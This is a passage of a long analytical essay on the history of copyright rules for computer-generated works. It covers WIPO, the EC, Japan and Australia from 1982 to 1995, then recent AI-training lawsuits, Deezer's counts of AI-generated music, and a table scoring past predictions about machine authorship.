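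LexBlog notes that repealing section 9(3) could make British law differ from that of countries with similar provisions. Those countries would then still have a rule that Britain had introduced and later dropped.

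## What international bodies, Japan and Australia decided, 1982–1995

Few countries followed Britain in writing a special rule for works without a human author. Between 1980 and 1995 two United Nations agencies, the European Community, Japan and Australia all considered the question. In the end, only Australia's advisers recommended a rule like the British one, and their parliament did not act on it.

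### Paris: whoever supplied the creative element

UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that administers copyright and patent treaties, called government experts to Paris to discuss computers and copyright. The experts first met in December 1980 (WIPO 1981). A second committee, with delegates from thirty states on both sides of the Cold War, met from June 7 to 11, 1982. The American delegate, Michael Keplinger, formerly CONTU's assistant executive director, was a vice-chairman. The Swedish chairman had to leave early, so Keplinger presided when the committee adopted its report.

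The committee made eighteen recommendations, printed with its report in WIPO's *Le Droit d'auteur* (1982). Twelve concern existing works stored in computers, and six concern new works made with computers. The delegates asked states to regard the computer "above all" as a technical means people use to get the results they want. They held that, in principle, only a person who supplied the creative element that qualified a work for copyright could own the copyright. A programmer would be a co-author only by contributing such a creative element.

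The delegates' rule improved on CONTU's 1978 answer, that the author is whoever employs the computer, because it did not favour the user, the programmer or anyone else in advance. A court would have to ask what each person had contributed. The delegates did not discuss what happens if nobody contributed enough, but their rule implies that nobody owns the work.

The delegates' report gives some worked examples, which the five-note tune program and its 1,074 acceptable tunes help to illustrate. A composer who sets up such a program and personally chooses one of its results is the author of that tune. If the composer asks a programmer to choose the elements of the piece, the two are normally co-authors, provided both did creative work. But the delegates held that when an outsider makes the final choice, choosing is not in itself an act of creation.

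The composer and the outsider might pick the same tune, so picking cannot be what makes the composer an author. The difference must be something the composer did beforehand, such as deciding on the rules. Someone who asks an image service for a picture in 2026 and keeps the best of twenty is much closer to the outsider, apart from having typed a description. The US Copyright Office took a similar view of such users in 2025, so the 1982 example still holds up very well.

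The delegates had in mind musical and literary works, applied art, compilations and translations. They expected people to remain in charge of the machine but were cautious about how long that would last, and found that copyright principles needed no change "for the moment". Some doubted whether anyone could cleanly separate the computer, as a mere instrument, from the program running on it. That was a good objection to the tool analogy, because a program, unlike a typewriter, contains choices that somebody has already made.

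Much of this caution was missing when De Freitas (1986) summarised the findings for Commonwealth governments in *Protection of Computer Software*. In his version the computer is "only a tool", however sophisticated, and the author is the person who conceived the product and gave the instructions. His own examples were a computer that puts statistics into tables and a synthesizer that plays music. He reported general agreement on the question and noted that Britain's White Paper of that year had also found no need for new law. Britain nevertheless passed section 9(3) in 1988.

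### Brussels: programs that write programs

The European Commission, which proposes the Community's laws, published a draft directive on software in January 1989. A directive obliges member states to change their own laws. The Commission's reasons, set out in its *Proposition de directive du Conseil concernant la protection juridique des programmes d'ordinateur* (1989), were mostly commercial. Copying was easy, and the term of protection for programs ranged from twenty-five years after creation in one country to seventy years after the author's death in another.

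The Commission described a program as a product of human intelligence and compared its steps to a poet's words or a painter's brushstrokes. It declined to define "computer program" in the directive because it feared the definition would soon be out of date.

The draft nevertheless had a clause on programs generated by other programs. The person or company that caused a program to be generated would exercise all the rights in it, unless a contract provided otherwise. The Commission explained that the human contribution to such programs could be quite modest and would become smaller, but that there was always a human author "in the widest sense".

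The Commission correctly predicted that the human contribution would shrink. But its claim that an author is always present is true only because "in the widest sense" includes someone who just started the process. Two months earlier, Britain's Parliament had given the rights to such a person while acknowledging that the work had no human author.

On May 14, 1991, the Council, where the member states' governments vote, adopted the *Council Directive 91/250/EEC on the legal protection of computer programs* (1991) without the clause or any other provision for generated programs. The drafting papers, which Cambridge University's Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Law lists in *Copyright: Computer Programs*, include summaries of thirteen rounds of talks in the Council's working party.

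The main dispute was over decompilation, which means translating a finished program back into a form that people can study. *Computer Programs in Europe* (Huet and Ginsburg, 1992) describes heavy lobbying on the issue. One group, which included IBM, Apple and Siemens, wanted the strongest possible copyright. Another, which included Bull, Olivetti and Fujitsu, wanted to build products that worked with other companies' programs. Neither had much reason to use its influence on generated programs, since in 1991 a company could usually point to employees who had written most of its code. That probably made the clause easy to give up, though it does not explain who wanted it removed.

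The directive, which had begun with a rule for machine-written programs, required a program to be its "author's own intellectual creation". In 2009 the European Court of Justice applied this test of originality to other kinds of work. The test is hard for machine-written works to pass, and it is now the main obstacle to using section 9(3).

The European Union still has no rule on computer-generated works, so the courts look for a human author. In October 2023 a court in Prague dismissed a claim over a picture of a contract being signed, which the claimant had generated with OpenAI's image model DALL-E. He could not prove that he was the author of the picture, and the court held that the model could not be an author. In 2025 a draft report for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed that content generated entirely by AI should stay outside copyright.

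The missing clause could matter more for software. Under the 1989 draft, a European company whose coding agents write its products would clearly have owned any copyright in the code. Under current law, it has to show that its engineers made creative choices in the code. But the clause covered only who could exercise the rights, so the company might still have had to prove that code no person wrote was original.

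### Geneva: authors too numerous to name

While the governments negotiated in Brussels, WIPO prepared a model copyright law for countries to copy if they wished. Its staff set out their thinking in the *Draft Model Law on Copyright* (1990), which government experts discussed in Geneva that July.

The staff thought the British Act rested on a presumption that computers could create works without any human creative contribution. They had "serious doubts" about this, at least for the time being. They cited the International Literary and Artistic Association, a body of copyright specialists, which had resolved in Quebec City in September 1989 that it was premature to accept the idea.

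They thought works that seem to have no author do have authors, but so many, or with such indirect contributions, that nobody can tell who did what. An encyclopedia has a similar problem when the work of dozens of contributors merges into one text. The first draft of the model law put computer output in the same category as encyclopedias, but national experts found that category too wide. The second draft gave computer output its own category, the "computer-produced work", a term the staff chose to avoid the word "generated".

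The explanation does not fit the tune program. One identifiable person wrote its four rules, but nobody chose the second note. The model law dealt only with works whose many contributors could not be identified, not with choices that nobody made.

The staff's description fits the millions of writers and artists who contributed indirectly to the output of a modern generative model, though the staff probably did not have such people in mind. Nobody can identify their shares in any one picture. If their contributions counted as authorship, the model law would have recognised them as authors but given the rights to somebody else. The staff wanted ownership to work much as it did in Britain, whose Act they thought had found "the best possible solutions" on who owns such works and for how long.

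The disagreement with Britain had one practical consequence, for protection abroad. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, obliges its members to protect one another's literary and artistic works. The staff believed it covers only human creations. A British flood table with no human author would therefore have copyright in Britain but probably not in France. If the law instead assumed that the table had human authors whom nobody could identify, France would have to protect it.

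The staff also accepted that artificial intelligence might one day produce the works that the British Act "supposed (or predicted?)". They wrote that such works would form a new category, and that governments would have to discuss what protection, if any, it deserved. This position was more careful than CONTU's because the staff doubted the machines of 1990, not machines in general. They could not tell whether Britain had made a forecast or just an assumption, and the evidence about the lobbyists suggests that it was mostly an assumption.

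Many of the experts in Geneva wanted further study and thought it premature to put any provision in the model law. Many others shared the staff's doubts about creative computers but disagreed on the remedy. Some accepted the new category, and others preferred to go back to the broader one that included encyclopedias.

WIPO took up the subject again at a symposium on the intellectual property aspects of artificial intelligence, held at Stanford University from March 25 to 27, 1991. The symposium could not bind any government. At the time, "artificial intelligence" mostly meant expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from specialists. The 306-page proceedings (WIPO 1991) include a chapter by the law professor J. H. Reichman, *Proprietary Rights in Computer-Generated Productions* (1991).

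The WIPO Copyright Treaty, which followed in 1996, covers computer programs and databases but has no provision on works without human authors. WIPO held a "Conversation" on intellectual property and AI in September 2019, twenty-eight years after the Stanford meeting (summarised in WIPO 2019). The delay did no obvious harm, since few works without human authors were worth arguing about in the meantime, but it left governments with no agreed position when generative models arrived three years later.

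### Japan: seven years of study

Japan spent more time on the subject than any of the others. A subcommittee of its Copyright Council, which advised the government, began studying computer-generated works in 1986. Japan's education ministry listed the five kinds the subcommittee was considering: computer graphics, machine translation, computer music, automatic programming and automatic database production (MEXT, 1993).

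That list has held up better than any other official description of the subject from the period. Generative models now do all five on a large scale. The main omission is original prose, which few people in 1986 would have expected from a machine. CONTU had relied mainly on comparisons with the camera and the typewriter, which made it easy to conclude that nothing had changed. The Japanese members considered particular technologies and could ask what each one left for a person to do.

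The subcommittee reported in November 1993 that Japan's Copyright Act did not need changing and that the government should keep watching the technology. It regarded computers as tools, provided that a person intended to express something with the computer and made a creative contribution to the result. The author would usually be the user, but someone who merely operated the machine would not qualify.

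The user who typed "a heron standing in a red rowing boat at dawn" and kept the first picture would meet the condition about intention. The user's contribution is doubtful, because the model determined the pose, the light and everything else the prompt left open. The Japanese test therefore leads to roughly the same result that American examiners now reach, and it came twenty-nine years before ordinary people could use such a service.

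On November 20, 2023, almost exactly thirty years after the report, a subcommittee of the Copyright Council's successor returned to the subject at a meeting on generative AI (Inoue 2024, *AI And Copyright (Draft Outline)*). In March 2024 the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, published its general understanding of the law. It kept the conditions of intention and contribution and explained how they apply to prompts. Detailed instructions about the expression count in the user's favour, but long instructions that convey only ideas do not. Making many attempts does not count by itself, though a user who studies each result and revises the instructions accordingly may become an author.

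Japan is more generous on that last point than the United States, where revising a prompt does not strengthen a copyright claim. Jason Allen, who used 624 prompts, would have a better case in Japan if he could show that he was steering the picture and not just trying again. Neither country has a special rule for computer-generated works, so the difference comes entirely from how officials interpret the ordinary copyright rules.

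Japan's legal prediction was sound, in the sense that officials can answer questions about most generated pictures without amending the existing Act. The recommendation to keep watching was less useful because, like CONTU, the subcommittee could not say what development should cause the government to act. The government returned to the subject seriously only when generated pictures were already widespread.

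### Australia: a rule that Parliament did not pass

Australia's Copyright Law Review Committee, which advised the government, issued a draft report on software in June 1993 and an amended final version, *Computer Software Protection*, in 1995. It recommended a provision like Britain's that would protect works without a human author and give the rights to the person who arranged for them to be made. Parliament never enacted the provision, so when computers had largely put a product together, Australian judges still had to apply an Act that assumed a human author. Two companies lost their cases as a result.

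The telephone company Telstra sued several smaller publishers for copying from its White Pages and Yellow Pages. It had won a similar case in 2002, when the judges accepted that the labour and expense of collecting the listings made a directory original. In 2009, in a dispute over television schedules, Australia's highest court put much more weight on an author's intellectual effort. Telstra then had to identify the people whose effort had produced its directories.

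It failed to do so before the trial judge in February 2010 and before three appeal judges that December. Many people had worked on the directories, but a computer system had applied the rules that selected and ordered the listings. One of the appeal judges, Nye Perram, accepted that a person who uses software to shape a work can be its author, but he thought this was not true where the software determines the form of the result. He compared this to an aeroplane on autopilot, which is flying itself.

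Perram's autopilot comparison is better than the one an English judge used in 1985, when he compared a computer to a pen and gave a programmer copyright in newspaper grids. A pilot who switches on the autopilot is responsible for the flight but doesn't make the small corrections that keep the plane level. In the same way, a person can be responsible for a work's existence without having made the choices in it, a distinction that CONTU missed.

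The second case, in 2012, was about safety data sheets for chemicals. Acohs's system stored the information in a database and assembled a sheet when a customer asked for one. Acohs accused a rival, Ucorp, of copying the source code behind the sheets. The Federal Court's appeal judges found no copyright in that code, because the programmers had written the system but not the code for any particular sheet, and the staff who entered the chemical data had not written code at all.

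Telstra and Acohs were in the position that British lobbyists had feared in the 1980s. Each had paid for a useful product and lost because no person had directly written it. The committee's rule would have settled who the author was, since both companies had plainly made the arrangements. But it might not have been enough, because Australian courts also require originality. If Parliament had copied Britain's wording without saying what originality means for a work nobody wrote, Telstra would have run into the problem that Goold identified in section 9(3). Still, a provision written for such works would have given the judges a reason to look for a way to protect them.

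### Did having a rule matter?

The Australian cases are the best evidence that someone can lose a lawsuit because a country has no rule like Britain's section 9(3). They are weaker evidence that a country needed such a rule, because a British publisher in Telstra's place could rely on the database right instead. Neither France nor Australia has a provision like section 9(3), but a French directory publisher could also rely on the database right, which Australia lacks.

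Telstra's directories also kept appearing after 2010 without copyright in the listings. Advertisers paid for them, and the internet threatened them much more than a rival printer did. The ruling weakened Telstra against its competitors, but it does not seem to have deprived Australians of telephone directories, which is the loss copyright is supposed to prevent.

It is hard to see that having a rule on the authorship of computer-generated works has had any effect on pictures, music and stories. Britain has had one since 1989, and in the pool-game case of 2006 a judge relied on it to name the programmer as author of any frames the program had created, though the claim failed for other reasons. No British court has yet applied it to a picture from a generative model. Japan and the European Union have no such rule. Their officials and judges ask how much a person contributed, and a British judge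 applying the European test of originality would have to do the same. People in all these places use the same image services, mostly run by American companies, and American law does not protect the bare output.

The rule could matter more for software, where the output is valuable and the human contribution is shrinking. A British company can at least argue that section 9(3) makes it the owner of code its agents wrote, an argument that its competitors in Germany or Australia don't have and that no court has tested.

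## Training data and the volume of output: what the reports said and left out

Almost every official who studied machine authorship before 1997 asked who should own a computer's output. The early bodies also discussed at length the works put into computers, though they imagined a different use for them, and they hardly mentioned the volume of output. In late 2026, the largest lawsuits over AI concern the works that developers used to train their models, and many artists worry more about the volume of output than about who owns it.

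### Input as copying

American officials decided early that putting a whole work into a computer counts as copying it. A draft copyright law of the early 1960s explicitly gave owners control over the use of their works in an "information storage and retrieval system". In 1965 the Register of Copyrights, Abraham Kaminstein, explained that the phrase was dropped from the bill because a specific rule in such a new field might turn out too broad or too narrow. But he added that copying an entire work onto punched cards or tape for input would still count as reproduction, unless fair use excused it. CONTU reprinted his explanation in its history of the Act.

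CONTU reached the same view in 1978. It held that storing a work in a computer's memory reproduces it, and that the right to do so belongs to the copyright owner. Making only one copy or letting people use it free was no defence, since a public library could not copy whole books for lending on those grounds either.

They made an exception for some research. A scholar could copy a text into a computer to prepare a concordance (an index of its words) or to analyse its syntax, because doing this by hand would take prohibitively long. The scholar then had to destroy the copy or ask the owner's permission to keep it.

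Suppose a company copies a novel into its computers in 2026 and trains a language model on it. By the commissioners' reasoning, the company has reproduced the novel and needs either permission or a fair use defence. It could argue that training is a very large syntactical analysis, since the model works out which words tend to follow which, and no person could do that by hand. The novelist could answer that the commissioners had a research project in mind, whereas the company is selling a product and may have kept the copy. Both sides could quote the same paragraph, so the commissioners settled that training involves copying but left open whether the law should excuse it.

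American courts later dropped the condition about destroying the copy, at least for search. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of library books so that people could search their text, and Google kept the scans.

Under Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, copying a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work includes "storing the work in any medium by electronic means". A British court would therefore easily find that the company copied the novel, if it did so in Britain. Since 2014 the Act has also allowed people with lawful access to a work to copy it for computer analysis in non-commercial research, which is close to what the commissioners wanted for concordances.

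### Why officials pictured a library

In October 1977 the National Bureau of Standards, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, published *Copyright in Computer-Readable Works*. The study discusses the Senate hearings of 1967, where authors, publishers and librarians had described what they expected computers to do to books. A central machine would hold the text and send it to hundreds of screens. A study that two of the witnesses cited predicted that the librarian of the future would be "a mechanic with a screwdriver", always ready to repair the equipment.

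Roy Saltman, who directed the Bureau's study, noted that the witnesses had given no time scale or costs, and that the great changes they forecast had not happened by 1977. He did not dismiss the forecast, because computers were getting cheaper and he thought libraries might one day hold many books in memory. Online libraries did become common about thirty years after the hearings.

The forecast explains the dispute, because if one stored copy could serve every reader, a publisher might sell only that copy. Copyright owners told Congress that computers had the potential "to destroy the entire market of authors and publishers", according to a 1967 House committee report that CONTU quoted. They wanted to control the entry of works into computers because they thought they would have no other chance to exercise control.

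The electronics industry wanted input to be free. Its lawyer, Graham McGowan, argued that a work inside a computer is not intelligible to any human being, so storing it harms nobody. He also thought dealing with every copyright owner would be "highly impractical". AI companies now make both arguments about training. The arguments were stronger in 1967, because McGowan's side accepted that owners should be paid when a computer printed the work out. A trained model may never print out a novel it was trained on, in which case a charge at output would pay the novelist nothing.

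The Bureau's answer to the cost of asking permission was the clearinghouse, an organisation that collects payments for many owners. The Bureau found that a blanket licence, which covers a whole catalogue for one fee, saves money when counting each use is expensive. This is a sensible way to think about training, because a developer may use millions of works and nobody can say how much each one contributed.

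The House committee came closest to describing training. It wrote that "mere scanning or manipulation" of a work's contents inside the system would fall outside the bill because it made no copy. The committee was presumably thinking of searches, but its distinction fits the company with the novel quite well, since loading the text is reproduction and the calculations that then adjust the model are a kind of manipulation.

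CONTU explained that Congress had assigned what went into a computer and what came out as separate subjects, so nobody on the commission had the job of connecting them. A generative model involves both. The commissioners addressed the connection once, in the passage on new works. CONTU advised that anyone who uses a data base to make a work must get permission from the data base's owner, and that unlawful use might limit or even destroy the user's own copyright in the result. This would be severe if applied to generative models, because a songwriter who used one could lose a copyright if the model's developer had not paid for its training songs.

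The technology of the time also made it natural to think in terms of retrieval. Saltman described data base users in 1977 asking for categories of information, learning how many items matched, reading the text on a screen and requesting a printout. The service was valuable because of its stored collection. Specialists abroad thought of it the same way. In February 1972, WIPO published a study by Eugen Ulmer on the copyright problems of "computer storage and retrieval" (WIPO 1972).

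There was already evidence that computers could use existing works as data. The Harvard team had published its hymn program in 1957, and in 1967 two scholars at Brown University published word counts from a collection of a million words of American prose. John McCarthy had warned the commission's staff that programs would read databases. Congress's instructions did not rule the subject out either. The 1967 bill to create the commission covered systems for "storing, processing, retrieving, and transferring information" (CONTU), and training is plainly a form of processing. But nobody had yet made money by having a machine learn from books, and no publisher had complained about it.

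### The training cases

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within days of each other. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books and scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought were both fair use. Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them as a general library, which Alsup held was not fair use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* emphasises that he judged the library separately from the training. The commissioners of 1978 would probably have agreed with him about the library, since they would not let even a scholar keep a copy indefinitely.

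Anthropic agreed to pay the authors a $1.5 billion settlement, roughly $3,000 a book. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates its approval to July 2026.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors who sued had produced almost no evidence that its model hurt their sales. He thought other authors with better evidence would often win, because a model can flood the market with competing works so that people buy fewer human ones, which lawyers call market dilution.

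Market dilution is the main idea that the early reports lack. In 1967 publishers feared that readers would consult a stored copy of a novel instead of buying it. Under Chhabria's theory, readers buy a different novel, written by a machine, that need not share a sentence with the original. Alsup had rejected the same complaint by comparing it to objecting that schools teach children to write well. The comparison is fair as far as learning goes, but schoolchildren do not produce thousands of novels in a few days.

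The Copyright Office's May 2025 report on training concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. Non-commercial research would probably qualify if its output did not reproduce the works, a position close to the commissioners' exception for concordances. Copying from pirate sites to make competing commercial work, when licences were reasonably available, probably would not. The Office accepted the dilution theory but acknowledged that it had little precedent in the courts. Unlike CONTU, the Office could look at what the models were producing.

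The first American appeal ruling on AI training came on September 29, 2026. Ross Intelligence had used thousands of headnotes, Thomson Reuters' summaries of points of law, to train a search engine for court opinions. The appeals court in Philadelphia rejected its fair use defence, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports. The commissioners would have found the product familiar, since lawyers were already searching legal data bases by computer in the 1970s. They had considered the copying of a data base to sell duplicates, but not its use to train a rival system.

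Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. The judges made a point of saying that Ross's was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning still threatens generative models, though he writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Mills goes further and reads the ruling as excluding fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging, which is a broad conclusion to draw from a case about one search engine. As of November 5, 2026, American courts had not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted work, according to Williams (2026) in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

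Britain's clear rule on storage has mattered less than one would expect. The photograph agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which developed the image model Stable Diffusion, in the High Court in London. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. It argued instead that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument because the model did not store Getty's pictures, and later gave Getty permission to appeal.

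Britain's 1988 copyright act covered a computer that holds a copy, but not a machine trained on copies abroad and brought to Britain with only what it learned from them. Some models may also hold their examples while others do not. The Harvard program repeated whole hymns at its longest setting, though it stored only counts of notes.

The UK government has not settled on a rule either. In December 2024 it proposed to let developers train on any work unless the owner opted out. Most respondents rejected the idea. People in the creative industries thought opting out would be impractical, and some in the AI sector complained that other countries were more permissive. On March 18, 2026 the government announced that it no longer preferred this option, but it did not choose another because it wants more evidence first.

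Barbara Ringer, then Register of Copyrights, had described a similar impasse to Congress in 1974, testifying that both sides of the argument over computer uses were expressing "fears rather than facts" (CONTU). Her description fits 2026 less well, because there are now facts about output as well as fears.

### How much comes out

The best public figures come from the French music service Deezer, which has run software to detect fully AI-generated tracks since early 2025. At that time it received about 10,000 a day, a tenth of all deliveries (We Rave You, *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated*, 2026). The daily number rose to about 50,000 in November 2025, or 34% (Deezer, 2025), and almost 75,000 in April 2026, or 44% (Deezer, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 2026). By October 13, 2026, it was nearly 90,000, and more than half of all deliveries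 on peak days, Wendel reported for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

The US Copyright Office registered almost 294,000 works of all kinds in fiscal year 1965. Deezer now receives about that many AI-generated tracks every three or four days.

Deezer sells its detection software, so it has a reason to draw attention to the problem, and its totals depend on what the software recognises. The figures are still consistent with each other, and they imply that deliveries of tracks not identified as machine-made stayed at roughly 75,000 to 100,000 a day from early 2025 to April 2026. An enormous amount of machine-made music has been added, but people do not seem to have stopped uploading their own.

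Most AI-generated music has very few listeners. Fully AI-generated tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. In this kind of fraud, someone uploads tracks and uses software to play them repeatedly and collect royalties. Deezer does not pay for these streams. It also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so their share of streams could be higher on services that recommend them.

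AI tracks do reach ordinary listeners. Of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey of eight countries, 74% of people who stream music thought they had none (Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). A single track was enough to count, even in a large collection, and the survey questioned different people, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

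The effect on musicians' income is much less certain. In the survey, 69% thought that fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods, but this measures opinion. A study for CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, estimated that nearly 25% of creators' revenues would be at risk by 2028. CISAC's members collect royalties for authors, so they have a stake in the issue. But unlike the estimates of the 1967 witnesses, this one includes a size and a date, so anyone will be able to check it in two years.

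### Could anyone have foreseen it?

By 1967, officials, publishers and the computer industry had already been through most of the argument about using works as computer input. On that point, defenders of the early bodies would be wrong to say that nobody could have predicted machines that learn from millions of works and then compete with the people who made them.

The defence is better for learning, but still not very good. CONTU's report does not cite the Harvard hymn study, which was by then more than twenty years old, and McCarthy had already raised the subject of programs that read. The commissioners had asked who must give permission when a person used a data base to write something new. They could also have asked what would happen if a program did so.

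The official record contains much less about the volume of output. In 1965, the Copyright Office's examiners expected more computer-made works, but they were worried about misleading application forms. The legislative history that CONTU compiled mentions authors losing sales to stored copies of their books, but not to new books made by machines.

The Bureau of Standards came close to identifying the economic problem. It observed that although each copyright is a monopoly over one work, a general reader can usually substitute one book for another, so authors compete with each other. It did not take the next step and ask what happens to authors when substitutes become almost free. Saltman was interested in the opposite danger, a single company controlling data essential to researchers. Elsewhere he called originality "an unlimited resource". Even if he was right, listeners have limited time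 and money to spend on music.

The idea that a machine might outproduce human authors appeared in fiction, though not as a forecast, a quarter of a century before CONTU reported. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), a machine called the versificator composes popular songs for the masses without human involvement. In Roald Dahl's story "The Great Automatic Grammatizator" (1953), the owners of a story-writing machine pay human authors to give up writing, and before long the machine produces half of the fiction published in English.

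Existing programs also gave some hint of how much machines could produce. Martin Klein had advertised speed as the point of his 1956 song program. David Cope later said he once left his music program running while he went out for a sandwich, and came back to 5,000 chorales in the style of Bach. That was in the 1980s, too late for CONTU but in time for the law professors of the 1990s. No official could have known when such output would become cheap for everybody, or how many works a model would need to learn from.

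## Which predictions held, which failed, and why

Forecasts made between 1957 and 1997 varied greatly in how easily they could be proved wrong. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, while Lord Young of Graffham promised only that investors would have confidence. Comparing the forecasts requires judging them all by the same rule.

A prediction is too vague to score if nothing that could have happened by December 2026 would have contradicted it. Otherwise, it held if what it described happened, and failed if that did not happen or happened after the forecaster's deadline. If the predicted result happened but the forecaster's reason for expecting it was mistaken, the prediction counts as having held for another reason.

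| Who | Year | Kind | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Capability | Within ten years a computer will be the world's chess champion | Failed; a computer first won a match against the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Capability | Within ten years a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Failed; the first candidate came in 1996 |
| Dreyfus | 1965 | Capability | Chess and ordinary language need an entirely different sort of computer | Failed; ordinary chips handle both |
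| U.S. Copyright Office | 1965 | Administrative | Computers will produce more works | Too vague to score |
| U.S. Copyright Office | 1965 | Administrative | Many applications will misstate the authorship, and examiners will register works they would have refused | Held |
| CONTU | 1978 | Capability | A computer does only what people direct it to do and contributes no authorship | Failed |
| CONTU | 1978 | Legal | Existing law covers works made with computers | Held for another reason |
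| McCarthy | 1978 | Legal | A definition of fair use that overlooks computer programs may produce anomalies | Too vague to score |
| Butler | 1982 | Legal | Some works made largely by computer fall outside US copyright | Held |
| Office of Technology Assessment | 1986 | Legal | If Congress does nothing, judges will in effect make the policy | Failed; the Copyright Office has made most of the decisions |
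| Lord Young | 1987 | Legal | Britain's Bill will let people invest in artificial intelligence with confidence | Failed; hardly anybody seems to use the protection |
| Miller | 1993 | Capability | For the foreseeable future, people will contribute enough to computer-made works to support a copyright | Held until about 2022 |
| Japan's Copyright Council | 1993 | Legal | The Copyright Act needs no change for computer-made works | Held |
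| Clifford | 1997 | Legal | Nobody will own what a creative program makes on its own | Held |

Some of these marks are debatable. The 1965 forecast of more computer-made works came true, but it gave no date or quantity, so one more drawing would have satisfied it. McCarthy's warning about fair use fails the test because he wrote that anomalies "may" follow. This is a defect in the test, which penalises careful wording. His warning was probably the most useful sentence anyone sent CONTU about machines and copyright, and American courts are now working through the problem he described.

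Lord Young's claim is also vague, but it concerned a rule's effect on investment, which someone could look for. The UK Government looked, and in March 2026 it reported minimal evidence that anyone actively used the protection or that it had a significant economic effect.

CONTU wrote that the tests for originality were well established and that the computer "should not affect them". That is a prediction about later computers as well, although its finding that no action was necessary "at this time" is not. Japan's subcommittee reached the same conclusion, but its forecast rates higher because its reason, that only a creative contribution makes someone an author, has lasted, whereas CONTU's expectation that the user would be the author has not held up.

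### Capability, legal and administrative predictions

Four of the five capability predictions failed. Simon and Newell expected too much too soon, while Dreyfus and CONTU described limits that later machines passed. All of them reasoned from the methods they knew, but machines later succeeded at chess through fast search and at language by learning from examples. Miller did better partly because he forecast how much people would contribute, which did not require knowing how the machines would work.

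Three of the seven legal predictions held, and a fourth held for another reason. A column in Communications of the ACM helps explain this by pointing out that software may be the author of a picture in fact without being its author in law. The law can therefore stay the same however good machines become, and a lawyer can predict that it will without deciding whether machines can compose.

Officials also had some power to make their legal predictions come true. The appeals court that ruled against Stephen Thaler in 2025 cited both the Copyright Office's 1973 manual and CONTU's report. Butler and Clifford had no such power, so their success is better evidence of foresight. These assessments could still change, because the ruling interprets an Act that Congress can amend. Tech Policy Press' *The Founders' Case for Human Authorship in the Age of AI* says the Office can keep its human authorship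 requirement "at least for now", and looks to the Constitution for a more durable basis.

The legal predictions that held were about what the law covered, while the two that failed were about how people would behave. The Office of Technology Assessment expected judges to step in where Congress did not, and Lord Young expected investors to respond to a rule.

Only one administrative prediction, the one about misleading applications, was precise enough to score. The examiners who made it had an advantage over everyone else in the table, because they were forecasting their own work from applications they had already handled. According to *The Evolution of Authorship* (Bridy, 2016), the Register's report that year named computer authorship as one of three major problems facing the Office. The examiners needed to know only that an examiner sees a form and a copy of the work and normally believes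 the form, not what computers would be able to do. But one success is too few to show that offices forecast their own work well.

### Was the 1965 question foresight?

Buteau's *AI authorship has been here before* summarises *The Future Was Then*, a 2026 article by Zvi Rosen in the *Indiana Law Review*. Rosen classes generative AI with the camera, the player-piano roll and music of chance as "mediated authorship", in which something between a person and the finished work shapes the result. He finds that the Copyright Office has consistently held for decades that human selection, arrangement or editing can earn protection but machine output alone cannot. On this reading, the examiners of 1965 were already asking the right question, and generative models have only made it come up more often.

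This describes well how the Copyright Office treated *Zarya of the Dawn*, where it separated the human arrangement from the machine-generated pictures. It is weaker as evidence of foresight, because the Office was following its own rule of sixty years, which is different from making a prediction.

The record is also less consistent than Rosen's account suggests. One of his models is chance music, in which the composer supplies a structure and leaves the details open, but in 1966 the Register doubted whether such music was always an author's writing. In 1978 CONTU credited the user with nearly all the authorship and presented this as the approach the Office already followed. Communications of the ACM reports that some commentators have since pressed the Office, unsuccessfully, to accept "authorship by adoption", under which users become authors by judging a machine's output and making it their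 own.

Blaszczyk, writing in 2025, is much less admiring and calls human authorship an ideology to which the law is "only nominally faithful". He argues that the Office does not intend its approach to do much to stop the AI revolution, and that requiring human authorship is unlikely to protect human authors. If he is right, the survival of the 1965 question shows only that officials like its wording. He understates the rule's effect on applicants, since Thaler lost his claim because of it. But he is right about authors' incomes, since a generated song competes with human ones whether or not it has copyright.

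### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for the failed forecasts is that officials listened to cautious experts. In 1990, for example, WIPO's staff followed copyright specialists who thought it was too early to accept that computers could be creative.

The explanation does not fit CONTU, where one would most expect it to. McCarthy told the commission that machines could in principle be creative, and the commissioners left that out. His letter, in the files of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, also shows how slight the consultation was. He apologised twice for not having more time, and ended by saying he was relieved to have the impression that the commission was doing a good job. Experts were not always cautious, either. In 1958 Simon and Newell forecast machines within ten years that arrived thirty years late, so a commission that believed them would have prepared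 far too early.

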